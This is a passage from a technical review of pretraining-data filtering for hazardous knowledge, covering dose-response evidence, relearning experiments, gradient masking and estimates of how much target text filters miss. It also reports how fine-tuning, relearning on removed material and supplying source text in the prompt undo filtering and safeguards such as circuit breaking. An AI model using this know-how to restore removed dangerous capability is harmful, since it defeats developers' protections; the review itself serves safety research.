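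But the score rises gradually, with no jump at 250 images. It is already nearly half of 0.36 at 100 images and reaches 0.36 at 700. An algorithm that divides a sequence into flat stretches will usually place a break somewhere even on a gradual slope. As with facts, the threshold is probably the point where a smooth curve reaches a chosen level of imitation, so limiting a model to 200 images would not reliably prevent it from imitating a style.

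The counts vary much less between datasets than the shares do. For celebrities, the threshold share is 1.6 per million images in the smallest dataset and 0.11 per million in the largest, a 15-fold difference, while the counts are almost the same. In the fine-tuning experiment, each politician's 250 images made up about 2% of the training data, while a similar count in the 2.3-billion-image dataset is about one image in ten million. This suggests that the count matters more than the share for imitating a particular person, which was not the case for the overall rate of unsafe images in *No Safe Dose*. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in design, and because fine-tuning starts from a model that can already draw faces and only has to connect one with a new name.

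Counting images under a single name also misses exposures. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 images under that spelling but scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Another 12,177 images were under the spelling "Thandie". Verma and colleagues found that most of the celebrities with high scores despite low counts also had other names.

Captions may leave out even more. The researchers ran face recognition on 100,000 random images to find ten very famous people. It found 120 matches, but only six of the captions named the person. They report missing at most 0.051% of images, but that is a percentage of all 100,000, including those that show none of the ten. Some matches may be errors, and a picture without a name probably does little to connect the name with the face. But if the matches are mostly right, a filter that searched captions for these names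 would miss most pictures of these people.

In a dataset of 2.3 billion images, 399 images are only 0.17 per million, well below the four per million for the text left behind in the earlier filtering example. But a captioned portrait, like a planted fact, is easier to learn from than instructions scattered through long technical documents.

### Languages that survived an English filter

Developers of early language models often tried to train them on English alone, which became an accidental test of imperfect filtering. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) measured how much foreign text remained in six supposedly English collections, including OpenWebText, an open recreation of the corpus OpenAI used for GPT-2. They ran a language classifier on every line (or on a sample, for C4, the largest collection)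 and found between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens per collection.

A classifier had been used to exclude foreign text from C4, but about 0.22% of the corpus was still not in English. Non-English text made up 0.78% of the training data for RoBERTa, an English model from 2019. The most common foreign language accounted for 0.05% of C4 and 0.15% of RoBERTa's data, or 500 and 1,500 tokens per million. These percentages are shares of the text left after filtering, so they do not give the fraction of foreign text that the filters missed.

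The models seem to have learned something from these remnants. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested English models on predicting missing words and identifying parts of speech in about 50 languages. The English models did worse on average than multilingual models, but RoBERTa averaged only 2.65 percentage points below one of them after fine-tuning on the part-of-speech task. T5, which was trained on C4, beat one multilingual model in German and Portuguese without fine-tuning.

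The larger RoBERTa model did better in languages that were more common in its training data (correlation of about 0.68 on both tasks). Similarity to English was a weaker predictor (0.30 to 0.35), so the results don't just reflect grammar that English shares with related languages.

RoBERTa also did better than T5 at identifying parts of speech, even though T5's training data, C4, contains more foreign text in total. This may be partly because foreign text made up a larger share of RoBERTa's data. But T5 also replaced many characters from non-Latin scripts with a placeholder for unknown text, so it could learn little from some of the documents the filter missed. The comparison therefore can't show whether the total amount of foreign text or its share of the data matters.

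The evidence is correlational, because no one randomly chose which languages would remain. Blevins and Zettlemoyer say the obvious next step is to retrain the models on text verified to be English, but they doubt that anyone could produce such a corpus at scale, since classifiers make mistakes and people can't check that much text by hand.

They also read 200 of the lines flagged as non-English in each collection. In C4, 22 of these lines mixed English with another language and four contained a text and its translation, compared with four and two in OpenWebText. The numbers are small, but they fit a general worry that the target material a classifier misses tends to resemble the text the developer wanted to keep. In this case, lines that mix languages or include a translation are probably unusually good material for learning to translate.

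The largest foreign language in C4 had a share 125 times as large as that of the residue in the filtering example. Learning a language also differs from learning a rare fact, because every sentence of Portuguese gives some practice in Portuguese. The language case is therefore better evidence about broad familiarity with a field, such as its vocabulary and ways of writing, than about knowledge of particular facts in it. Gaber and colleagues found that models can even know two languages without sharing facts between them.

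### A procedure with a threshold

Procedures are closer to what makes a capability hazardous than styles or languages are. Gu and colleagues tested whether the threshold they had found for biographies also applies to calculating the slope of a line through two points, (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁).

They took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples that used random coordinates from 0 to 99. They mixed the modified collection with ordinary web text in different proportions, trained models from scratch, and tested them on 1,000 new problems. As with biographies, accuracy stayed low until the model, or the share of mathematics in its training data, was large enough, and then rose quickly.

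The models did more than recall answers. When mathematics made up 40% of the training text, the model was trained on fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems, yet it answered 60% of the test questions correctly.

The experiment does not give a threshold for the number of slope examples, because the proportions refer to the whole mathematics collection, which included other material. Gu and colleagues came closer to a threshold in a second experiment, where they added worked examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers. These examples made up less than 0.02% of the collection. When mathematics made up half of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples. The examples accounted for fewer than 100 of every million tokens in its training text.

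A model of the same size had learned almost none of the invented biographies after seeing each about 3,000 times, when biographies made up a fifth of the training text. The likely reason for the difference is that, as with hidden triggers, the other examples all teach one short rule, which helps the model predict a long stretch of text each time. The rule is therefore worth learning at a much lower share of the text than a biography is.

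This means that documents showing the same method add up as exposures to it, even if they have no fact in common. If a filter misses 2,000 documents, they might contain 20 exposures to a given fact but 2,000 exposures to a basic method of the field. However, the two tasks are very simple, and the examples were clean, complete and similar in format to the test questions. Real documents often leave out steps, and a laboratory method requires decisions that a slope calculation doesn't.

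### Reasoning that draws on many documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) started with answers from trained models and looked for the training documents that had made those answers more likely. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple math problems on arithmetic, slopes or linear equations.

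Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a given document had slightly more weight in training. They did this for 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total. Retraining the model without each document would show its effect exactly, but that is impractical for millions of documents.

For factual questions, each answer depended mostly on its own set of documents. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero, even though answers to many of the intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the sample.

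The influential documents for the mathematical questions tended to show a method instead. Documents that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers. For the larger model, eight documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared a total of 51 times in the top-100 lists for the 20 slope questions, an average of about six lists each.

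Individual documents generally influenced the mathematical answers less than the factual ones, after adjusting for how much information the answer contained. For the mathematical answers, the models seem to have combined small contributions from many sources. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times more common among the influential documents for mathematical questions than in the training data overall. Other sources of computer code were about twice as common among those documents.

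The sample covered only a small part of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents it missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the documents they found were clearly relevant and the pattern mostly disappeared for questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. The calculation also ignored fine-tuning and part of the network. The study shows which documents in the sample helped the models, but not how many they needed.

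### Why a skill has no single count

If many kinds of document contribute to a skill, counting exposures means deciding how much each kind is worth. A complete worked example probably teaches more than a bare formula, and a formula more than an exercise on a related topic. One could write the total as a weighted sum:

effective exposures = *w*₁ × *n*₁ + *w*₂ × *n*₂ + …

Here *n* is the number of documents of each kind, and *w* is how much one of them teaches compared with a complete example. For a simple fact, documents that state it have a weight near 1 and most others have a weight of 0, so the sum is close to the number of documents that state the fact. For a skill, millions of documents may have small weights, and nobody has measured those weights.

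The weights strongly affect how much a filter reduces effective exposure. In the filtering example, the corpus had 100,000 target documents and the filter left 2,000. Suppose each target document is a complete example of some skill, with a weight of 1, and the corpus also has 10 million harmless documents on neighbouring subjects. The table shows the effective exposures for different weights of the harmless documents.

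| Weight of a harmless document | No filter | 98% recall | 99.8% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 0.0001 | 101,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 110,000 | 12,000 | 10,200 |
| 0.01 | 200,000 | 102,000 | 100,200 |

If a harmless document contributes a thousandth as much exposure as a target document, raising the filter's recall from 98% to 99.8% lowers effective exposures by only 15%, because the model learns most of the skill from the harmless text. A better filter can't do much about that without removing ordinary science.

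The sum is too simple for skills with several steps, because extra practice in one step cannot make up for never having seen another. For example, calculating a slope requires subtraction, division and knowing which difference to divide by which. Gu and colleagues replaced the documents that mentioned slopes, but the rest of the corpus could still teach arithmetic. So a model may need target documents only for the steps that harmless text doesn't cover. A filter works best on a skill if at least one essential step appears almost exclusively in the documents it removes. If every step is common and only the combination is rare, the model might work it out from a few examples.

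### How harmless text lowers the exposure needed

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that data containing no facts or natural language can help a model learn from real text. They generated sequences with simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or combining two lists, and trained models on them before ordinary pretraining. Adding a number of these tokens equal to only 0.1% to 0.3% of the ordinary tokens improved models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

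After this preparation, a model needed 55% of the usual amount of web text to reach the same loss. The figure was 67% for code and 86% for mathematics problems. In separate tests on very small models, training on sequences of balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on retrieving an item from a list. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within their best sequences, the benefit disappeared, so the models must have learned from the structure. Small amounts of this data were often enough, and more was not clearly better.

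The models probably learned general operations, such as copying an item or keeping track of an order, so they didn't have to learn these from the real text. If the same reduction applied to a hazardous procedure that takes 1,000 exposures to learn from web text alone, a model would need about 550. This is speculative, because Jiang and colleagues measured loss on whole collections of text and did not test any rare skill within them.

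Large models have already trained on a great deal of code and mathematics, so they probably have some of this saving already and may need fewer examples of a new procedure than the small models in controlled experiments. The saving may not carry over to arbitrary facts. Practice in sorting lists makes it easier to learn another method for handling lists, but it gives no information about where an invented person was born.

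## Models trained on filtered corpora

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers remove a subject from a pretraining corpus, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on the full corpus. The filtered model is still trained on whatever the filter missed and on harmless text about related subjects. If it scores no better than chance on a test of the removed subject, that text wasn't enough to teach it the subject, at least for a model of that size and as measured by that test.

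### Removing the target biology from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text (about 410 million documents), then on a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and worked questions. Their keyword list flagged 8.42% of the web documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the documents in the final training stage. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A two-step filter ran the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those scored as harmless, which cut removals in the final training stage to 4.96%. They trained every model on the same number of tokens.

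Both filters were tried in both stages, and the models were tested on the two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio, one without the guessable questions and one with the answer options hidden. The general score is the average of four tests of school subjects, common sense and reading.

| Filter on web text | Filter in final stage | No guessable questions | Options hidden | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
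| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters clearly lowered the biology scores and left the general score about the same or slightly higher. Every filtered model scored within sampling error (about ±2.6 percentage points) of chance when the answer options were hidden, but still scored about ten points above chance when they were visible. The differences between the filters are too small to interpret.

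The strictest filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance on the test that showed the answer options, and the entire advantage on the test that hid them.

The filtered models might have scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about science. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model and the unfiltered one on about 99,000 keyword-filtered multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

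Another of their experiments suggests that the visible answer options contain clues to the correct answer. They had a language model rewrite the target papers with false information, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers. This often raised the models' scores, although false statements can't teach the right answers. The researchers suspect that the models became more familiar with biological language and so got better at exploiting clues in the questions.

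The test with hidden options is therefore probably the better measure of knowledge, but it would miss small effects. For the strictest filter, sampling error allows a true score of up to 27%, which would mean the model kept about 18% of the unfiltered model's advantage.

A score at chance also doesn't prove that the documents the keyword list missed would be too few to matter if a more precise filter had missed them. The list removed a lot of ordinary biology along with the target material, and a model trained on that biology might have learned more from the same missed documents.

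### How a drop of three points becomes a 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and report that this reduced performance on questions about dangerous knowledge by 33%. Accuracy itself fell by only 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. The larger figure comes from measuring performance as accuracy above the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

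share of performance kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over chance was one-third smaller than the unfiltered model's. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points, and if these are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. The researchers picked this cut-off from several they tried, which may make the result look slightly better than a fresh run would. At this cut-off, they found no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless abilities, including chemistry and biology.

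The reduction Chen and colleagues report is smaller than the one in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, but the reason is unclear. The filter may have missed more hazardous text, or the model may have learned more of the answers from harmless science. The model may also have learned so little that much of its advantage over guessing came from clues in the answer options, which filtering wouldn't remove. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and don't say how much text they removed.

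### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford tried to keep models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They compared discarding whole documents with filtering individual tokens. In one version of token filtering, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also replaces them in the input.

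The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. The token classifier flagged at least one medical token in 77% of all documents. So roughly three in five documents passed the document filter despite containing some medical text, often only a few words.

After either kind of filtering, the largest model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects unrelated to medicine. Free-form answers showed more of a difference. A language model judge rated the token-filtered models' answers at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering lowered the ratings less. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model answered that a cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. It still mentioned coughing and sneezing, so it had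 learned some of the vocabulary without the knowledge to use it properly.

### How to calculate compute slowdown

Exam scores near chance can't show which of two filters works better, so Rathi and Radford also used loss. To express a difference in loss as an amount of computing, they calculated a compute slowdown:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes, and plot their loss on medical text against the computing used to train them, with logarithmic scales on both axes.
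2. Measure the filtered model's loss on the same text.
3. Find the point on the unfiltered curve with that loss, and read off the computing it took.
4. Divide the computing used for the filtered model by this amount.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering slowed learning of medical text about 30-fold, and token removal slowed it more than 7,000-fold. An unfiltered model could therefore predict medical text as well as the token-filtered one with less than 1/7,000 of the training compute.

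These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes, because training compute grows with the square of model size when the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed. With a 30-fold slowdown, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data predicts medical text about as well as a 330-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, it does about as well as a 22-million-parameter model. That is smaller than the smallest model in the stated range, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending the curve and is less certain than the 30.

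Moderate differences in loss can also cause large slowdowns, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute lowered an unfiltered model's loss by 11%, a filtered model with a loss 19% higher than the unfiltered model's would have a 30-fold slowdown, and one with a loss 56% higher would have a 7,000-fold slowdown.

### Why the slowdown grows with model size

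Both kinds of filtering produced larger slowdowns in larger models, which Rathi and Radford describe as filtering becoming more effective with scale. The slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, which also improves as it grows, so this result need not conflict with the evidence that larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact.

Suppose that the loss of unfiltered models falls as *C*^−*a*, where *C* is the amount of computing, and that the loss of filtered models falls more slowly, as *C*^−*b*. Setting the two losses equal gives:

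compute slowdown ∝ *C*^(1 − *b*/*a*)

If *b* is half of *a*, a hundredfold increase in computing makes the slowdown ten times larger. The filtered model's loss on medical text still falls over the same range. A growing slowdown means the filtered model is falling further behind an unfiltered one, but it may still be learning more medicine than a smaller filtered model would. For a safety filter, the model's absolute level of capability matters more than this gap, because it determines how much the model can help a user do something dangerous.

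### End points and partial curves

Most of these experiments compare one or two filters with no filter, so they show a model's capability at high exposure and at one or two lower levels, but not how it changes between them. A model that scores at chance after filtering might still have done so with ten times as much hazardous text left in the corpus, or it might have been close to learning the subject.

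A few of the experiments come closer to a dose-response curve. Chen and colleagues tried several cut-offs, but they plotted performance on dangerous questions against performance on harmless ones. Converting their results into a dose-response curve would require knowing how much dangerous text remained at each cut-off, which depends on the filter's recall on the real corpus. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed between 3% and 50% in models with 521 million parameters. At any given loss on medical text, filtering tokens harmed performance on biology less than filtering whole documents did. However, the share of tokens removed doesn't show how much of the targeted text the filter missed, and stricter cut-offs also removed more harmless text.

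Rathi and Radford also varied when filtering began. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective, measured by compute slowdown. The early medical text evidently had an effect that lasted through the remaining 60% of training. But the models trained on all of the medical text during the first 40%, which is far more than a good filter would let through.

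O'Brien and colleagues have already trained a model that could supply another data point. Its filter used a much higher cut-off and removed only 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of those in the final training stage. They released the model but published no biology scores for it. Testing it would cost far less than training a new one, and would show whether a model still scores near chance when the filter removes about a ninth as many web documents as the strictest one.

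### Relearning as a second measure of dose

Another way to measure the exposure a model needs is to train a filtered model on the missing subject and count the tokens it takes to match the unfiltered model. Researchers usually do this to find out how easily someone who downloads the model could undo the filtering. But the count is also a rough estimate of how much material on the subject makes up for its absence from pretraining.

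Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology articles from English Wikipedia and trained models with 254 million parameters on the rest. Biology articles made up about 137 million (3.7%) of the corpus's 3.7 billion tokens. A model trained without those articles then needed 85 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model's loss on biology articles. A stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, raised the figure to 92 million.

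A comparison model was trained on all the articles and then put through an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's processing of a chosen subject. It caught up after only 13 million tokens, probably because the unlearning had left much of the knowledge in place. The filtered models had to learn that knowledge for the first time, and they needed nearly two-thirds as much biology text as the first filter had removed.

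Glarou and Jaggi got a very different result for medicine. Their largest model had 1.03 billion parameters, and filtering removed about 4 billion tokens. After document filtering, the model needed only 100,000 tokens of text from PubMed, a library of medical papers, to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed text.

DETER is a training method designed to make relearning harder. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it adds one step that raises the model's loss on some of the removed medical documents. A model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens to relearn, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone.

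O'Brien and colleagues' models were still resistant to relearning after 305 million tokens. This total counts two passes through the same papers, so the models were trained on only about half that much unique text.

| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens removed before training | Target tokens in later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About 42 billion, much of it harmless | 305 million | Still resistant |
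| Shilov and colleagues, biology filter | 254 million | About 137 million | 85 million | Matched unfiltered loss |
| Shilov and colleagues, stricter filter | 254 million | 137 million plus related subjects | 92 million | Matched unfiltered loss |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | 1.03 billion | About 4 billion | 0.10 million | Matched unfiltered loss |
| Glarou and Jaggi, token filter | 1.03 billion | About 4 billion | 0.23 million | Matched unfiltered loss |
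| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | 1.03 billion | About 4 billion | 2.09 million | Matched unfiltered loss |

The amounts removed are estimates based on the published percentages. The figure for O'Brien and colleagues covers only web text and assumes the flagged documents are of average length.

### Why the relearning counts differ so much

These counts range from 0.10 million to more than 305 million tokens. The earlier filtering example leaves 2 million tokens of target text, 20 times the lowest count and less than a hundredth of the highest. Whether the remaining text looks dangerous therefore depends on which experiment it is compared with.

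Writing style probably explains part of the difference. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested their models on Wikipedia, so their filtered models had already learned the style of its articles and had to learn mainly the biology. Glarou and Jaggi trained theirs on educational web pages and tested them on medical papers, so their filtered model could lower its loss quickly by learning the papers' style. Their unfiltered model had also trained mostly on web pages, but it got no extra training on PubMed before the comparison. Fine-tuning both models on the same papers would make the comparison fairer.

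The lowest count, 0.10 million tokens, is about the length of a novel. So little text is unlikely to have made up for the loss of 4 billion tokens of mostly medical material, and Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that it didn't fully do so. They continued training the largest models well past the point where all of them had matched the unfiltered loss on PubMed. At the end, the DETER model was still worse than the document-filtered one at predicting correct answers to medical exam questions. Two models can therefore reach the target loss while differing in medical knowledge.

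O'Brien and colleagues measured relearning by counting correct answers. A model can become much better at predicting text about a subject before it gets many more questions right, so this measure probably makes relearning look harder than measuring loss on the same models would.

Filtered models also differ in how much they know before relearning starts. Rathi and Radford found stray medical text throughout the same web collection that Glarou and Jaggi used, so a document-filtered model already knows some medicine. This is consistent with the relearning count falling by more than half when document filtering replaced token filtering.

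The DETER model and the document-filtered model trained on the same filtered text, but the DETER model needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up. It had unlearned some of what it would otherwise have picked up, so the amount of medical text it needed reflects that damage as well as the lack of exposure.

Glarou and Jaggi's results across model sizes bear on whether the count or the share matters. As models grew from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, the relearning count after document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens to 0.10 million. The amount of text removed grew about ninefold, so the larger models caught up after training on a much smaller share of what they had missed. This resembles the near-constant counts in the poisoning experiments, although learning a style could produce the same pattern.

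Even a perfect relearning test would probably underestimate how much hazardous text a filter would have to miss for a model to acquire the capability in ordinary pretraining. The model sees the relearning text all at once at the end, so it has little time to forget it, whereas the missed documents are spread throughout pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues add that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount of fine-tuning. They think obtaining good text on a truly hazardous subject would be harder than training on it, but how the quality of that text affects the amount needed is still poorly understood.

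### Why filtering works less well against toxicity

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked much less well at preventing compliance with harmful requests. They tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of which was trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into complying, and a prompt containing examples of compliance made it comply considerably more easily than the other.

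This supports O'Brien and colleagues' conjecture that filtering works better against precise knowledge than against general tendencies. The evidence is limited because the biology and toxicity experiments used different models, filters and tests. O'Brien and colleagues also warn against assuming that results from such small models will hold for larger ones.

The image experiments suggest that training data can affect a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe training images strongly affected how often a model produced nudity and sexual content, but had almost no effect on how often it produced hate and self-harm content. They attribute the difference to how concrete the content is. Nudity is visible in the image itself, while hate often depends on context, so examples of it may teach a model less.

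A developer can still train a model to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

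The filtered models could still recognize medical text. A simple classifier trained on a filtered model's internal activations separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one trained on the unfiltered model's, and the gap shrank in larger models. But in a test on small models, token filtering made it much harder to tell subfields such as neurology and infectious disease apart. These results suggest that a model needs much less exposure to recognize a subject than to learn its details.

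### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of target papers. Models answered each question first without the abstract and then with it. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to extract an answer from a technical passage.

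A model with a search tool can look up what it never learned, which limits what any safe level of hazardous text left after filtering can guarantee. *Deep Ignorance* and a later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), both list retrieval as a weakness of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could find the text without the model's help, so the model may add little. It could add more if the text is easy to find but hard to understand, but their test doesn't measure this.

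Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of the target subject. It made the filtered models much worse at answering questions, even when they were given the abstract. But fine-tuning combined with the abstract defeated every safeguard tested.

A filtered model's ability to use information it is given can be an advantage for a developer that keeps the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving approved users, such as medical researchers, a version connected to a database of the removed material. Everyone else would use the same filtered model without the database.

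## What happens when a filter misses some of its target

A few experiments let a chosen fraction of the target text through the filter, rather than only comparing filtered and unfiltered models. To apply their results, a developer needs to know how much of that text a real filter misses, and the usual recall figures are a poor guide to this.

### Letting a known share of Spanish through

Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning Spanish. They had a language model translate a synthetic collection of simple English children's stories into Spanish, and used both the English (466 million tokens) and the Spanish (718 million) to train a 64-million-parameter model. Because they knew which stories were Spanish, they could set exactly the share of them that the filter missed. They discarded the rest of the Spanish stories and measured the model's loss on held-out ones.

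Under plain filtering, this loss dropped quickly as soon as even a few Spanish stories got through. But a miss rate of 1% still left about 7 million Spanish tokens, or 1.5% of everything the model trained on. That share is nearly 4,000 times larger than in the earlier filtering example, where four tokens per million remain.

The loss would also drop quickly at first if it changed roughly with the logarithm of the dose, as accuracy on facts does. The early drop doesn't mean that a handful of stories can teach a model Spanish.

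### Converting a loss into an amount of text

Shilov and colleagues also trained ordinary models on all of the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded the loss on Spanish for each amount. The result is a dose-response curve for a whole language. With it, they could take any model's loss and find how many Spanish tokens would have produced the same loss in ordinary training. They used this to define a measure called leakage:

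leakage = equivalent number of target tokens / number of target tokens missed

Plain filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns from the missed text in the ordinary way.

Their alternative to filtering, gradient masking, keeps the Spanish text in training but reserves a small part of the network for it. Training on text labelled as Spanish changes only that part, which the researchers delete when training ends. Spanish stories that the labelling missed can change the whole network, but in practice they mostly change the reserved part, so deleting it also removes most of what the model learned from them.

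With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model trained on 144 million missed Spanish tokens, but its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000. The ratio of these two counts, called leakage, is about 0.007. Since 965,000 tokens is 0.13% of the Spanish, a plain filter would need to catch about 99.87% of it to match what masking achieved by catching 80%. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was missed, and it was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

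Masking makes training less efficient. With 1% of the Spanish missed, the masked model finished training with about the same English loss that the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through. Spanish may also be an unusually easy case, because many of its tokens never appear in the English stories, whereas hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with harmless biology. However, masking did remove more biology than filtering in the same researchers' Wikipedia experiment.

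In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on 800-million-parameter models and on subjects closer to real hazards, including virology and cybersecurity. Each subject supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training text. When they removed the labels from half of all the data, a plain filter missed about half of each subject's text, and their method removed the subjects much more thoroughly than the filter did.

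### What labelling errors cost

Rathi and Radford took their best token classifier, flipped some of its labels at random, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on text filtered with the altered labels. A flip turns a medical token into a miss, or a harmless token into a false alarm. Compute slowdown on medical text fell as a power of the error rate:

compute slowdown ∝ (error rate)^−*k*

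As with Spanish, the first errors weaken the filter most. If *k* were 1, for example, raising the error rate from 1% to 2% would halve the slowdown, while raising it from 20% to 21% would reduce the slowdown by only about 5%.

The experiment did not test error rates as low as a safety filter would aim for. The unaltered classifier agreed with the reference labels on 89% of tokens. Flipping a share *r* of its labels raises the error rate to 0.11 + 0.78*r*, so the lowest error rate the experiment could test was 11%. Some of that 11% may be mistakes in the reference labels, which the researchers generated automatically and describe as noisy.

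A filter's error rate is different from its miss rate, because errors also include text that the filter wrongly removes. If a fifth of a corpus is medical, an error rate of 11% could mean that the filter misses more than half of the medical text, or that it misses none and wrongly removes about 14% of everything else.

Randomly flipped labels probably do more harm than the same number of a classifier's own mistakes. Classifiers tend to mislabel borderline text, such as a general remark about diet, whereas a random flip may let through the name of a drug. Still, when Rathi and Radford compared six classifiers, each set to label exactly 20% of tokens as medical, the more accurate ones generally made better filters.

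### Trading precision for recall

A developer with a mediocre classifier can still reduce misses by lowering its cut-off. When Rathi and Radford did this, removing up to 50% of tokens, the loss rose on medical text but also on everything else. The trade-off improved as models grew. Their explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the harmless text, and a larger model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains.

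An acknowledged weakness of this approach is that a model that can learn harmless subjects from less text might also learn dangerous ones from the few dangerous samples the filter misses.

Adding a second filter can raise or lower the miss rate, depending on how the developer combines the two. The two-step filter of O'Brien and colleagues removes a document only if both the keyword list and the classifier flag it. Suppose the list flags 98% of target documents and the classifier flags 95% of those. Together they catch 93.1%, so adding the classifier raises the miss rate from 2% to 6.9%.

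The developer could instead remove a document if either filter flags it. If the filters' mistakes were independent, the miss rate would fall to 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. But if both miss the same kinds of document, the second filter mostly adds false alarms.

### Estimating the residue in a real corpus

The basic calculation is simple:

residue = number of target documents × miss rate

In a real corpus, both numbers are unknown, but one can estimate the number of target documents from what the filter flags. Multiplying the flagged documents by the filter's precision gives the number of target documents it caught. The residue is then:

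residue = flagged documents × precision × (1 − recall) / recall

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged about 34.5 million web documents. In testing, the list had 98% recall and at least 44% precision. Those figures may not hold on the web, so the table shows how the estimate changes with recall and precision.

| Precision on the web | Target documents caught | Missed at 98% recall | Missed at 90% recall |
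|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 15.2 million | 310,000 | 1.7 million |
| 11% | 3.8 million | 77,000 | 420,000 |
| 1% | 345,000 | 7,000 | 38,000 |

The middle row is a guess based on the version of the filter with a much higher cut-off, which removed about 11% as many web documents as the keyword list did.

So the filtered models probably trained on at least several thousand target documents, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and still scored no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. That is more reassuring than the 2,000 documents in the running example would suggest. However, the highest estimate in the table is about 240 times the lowest. "Target" is also a broad category here, so many of the missed documents may not have contained the answer to any test question.

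### How to measure a miss rate

A developer can measure a filter's precision fairly easily by reading a sample of what it removed. To measure recall, the developer needs a set of target documents found without using the filter, and then runs the filter on them and counts how many it misses.

Suppose a filter catches all 300 documents in a test set of material it should remove. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so this result can't rule out a 1% miss rate with much confidence. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three: after *n* documents without a miss, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range for the miss rate is about 3/*n*.

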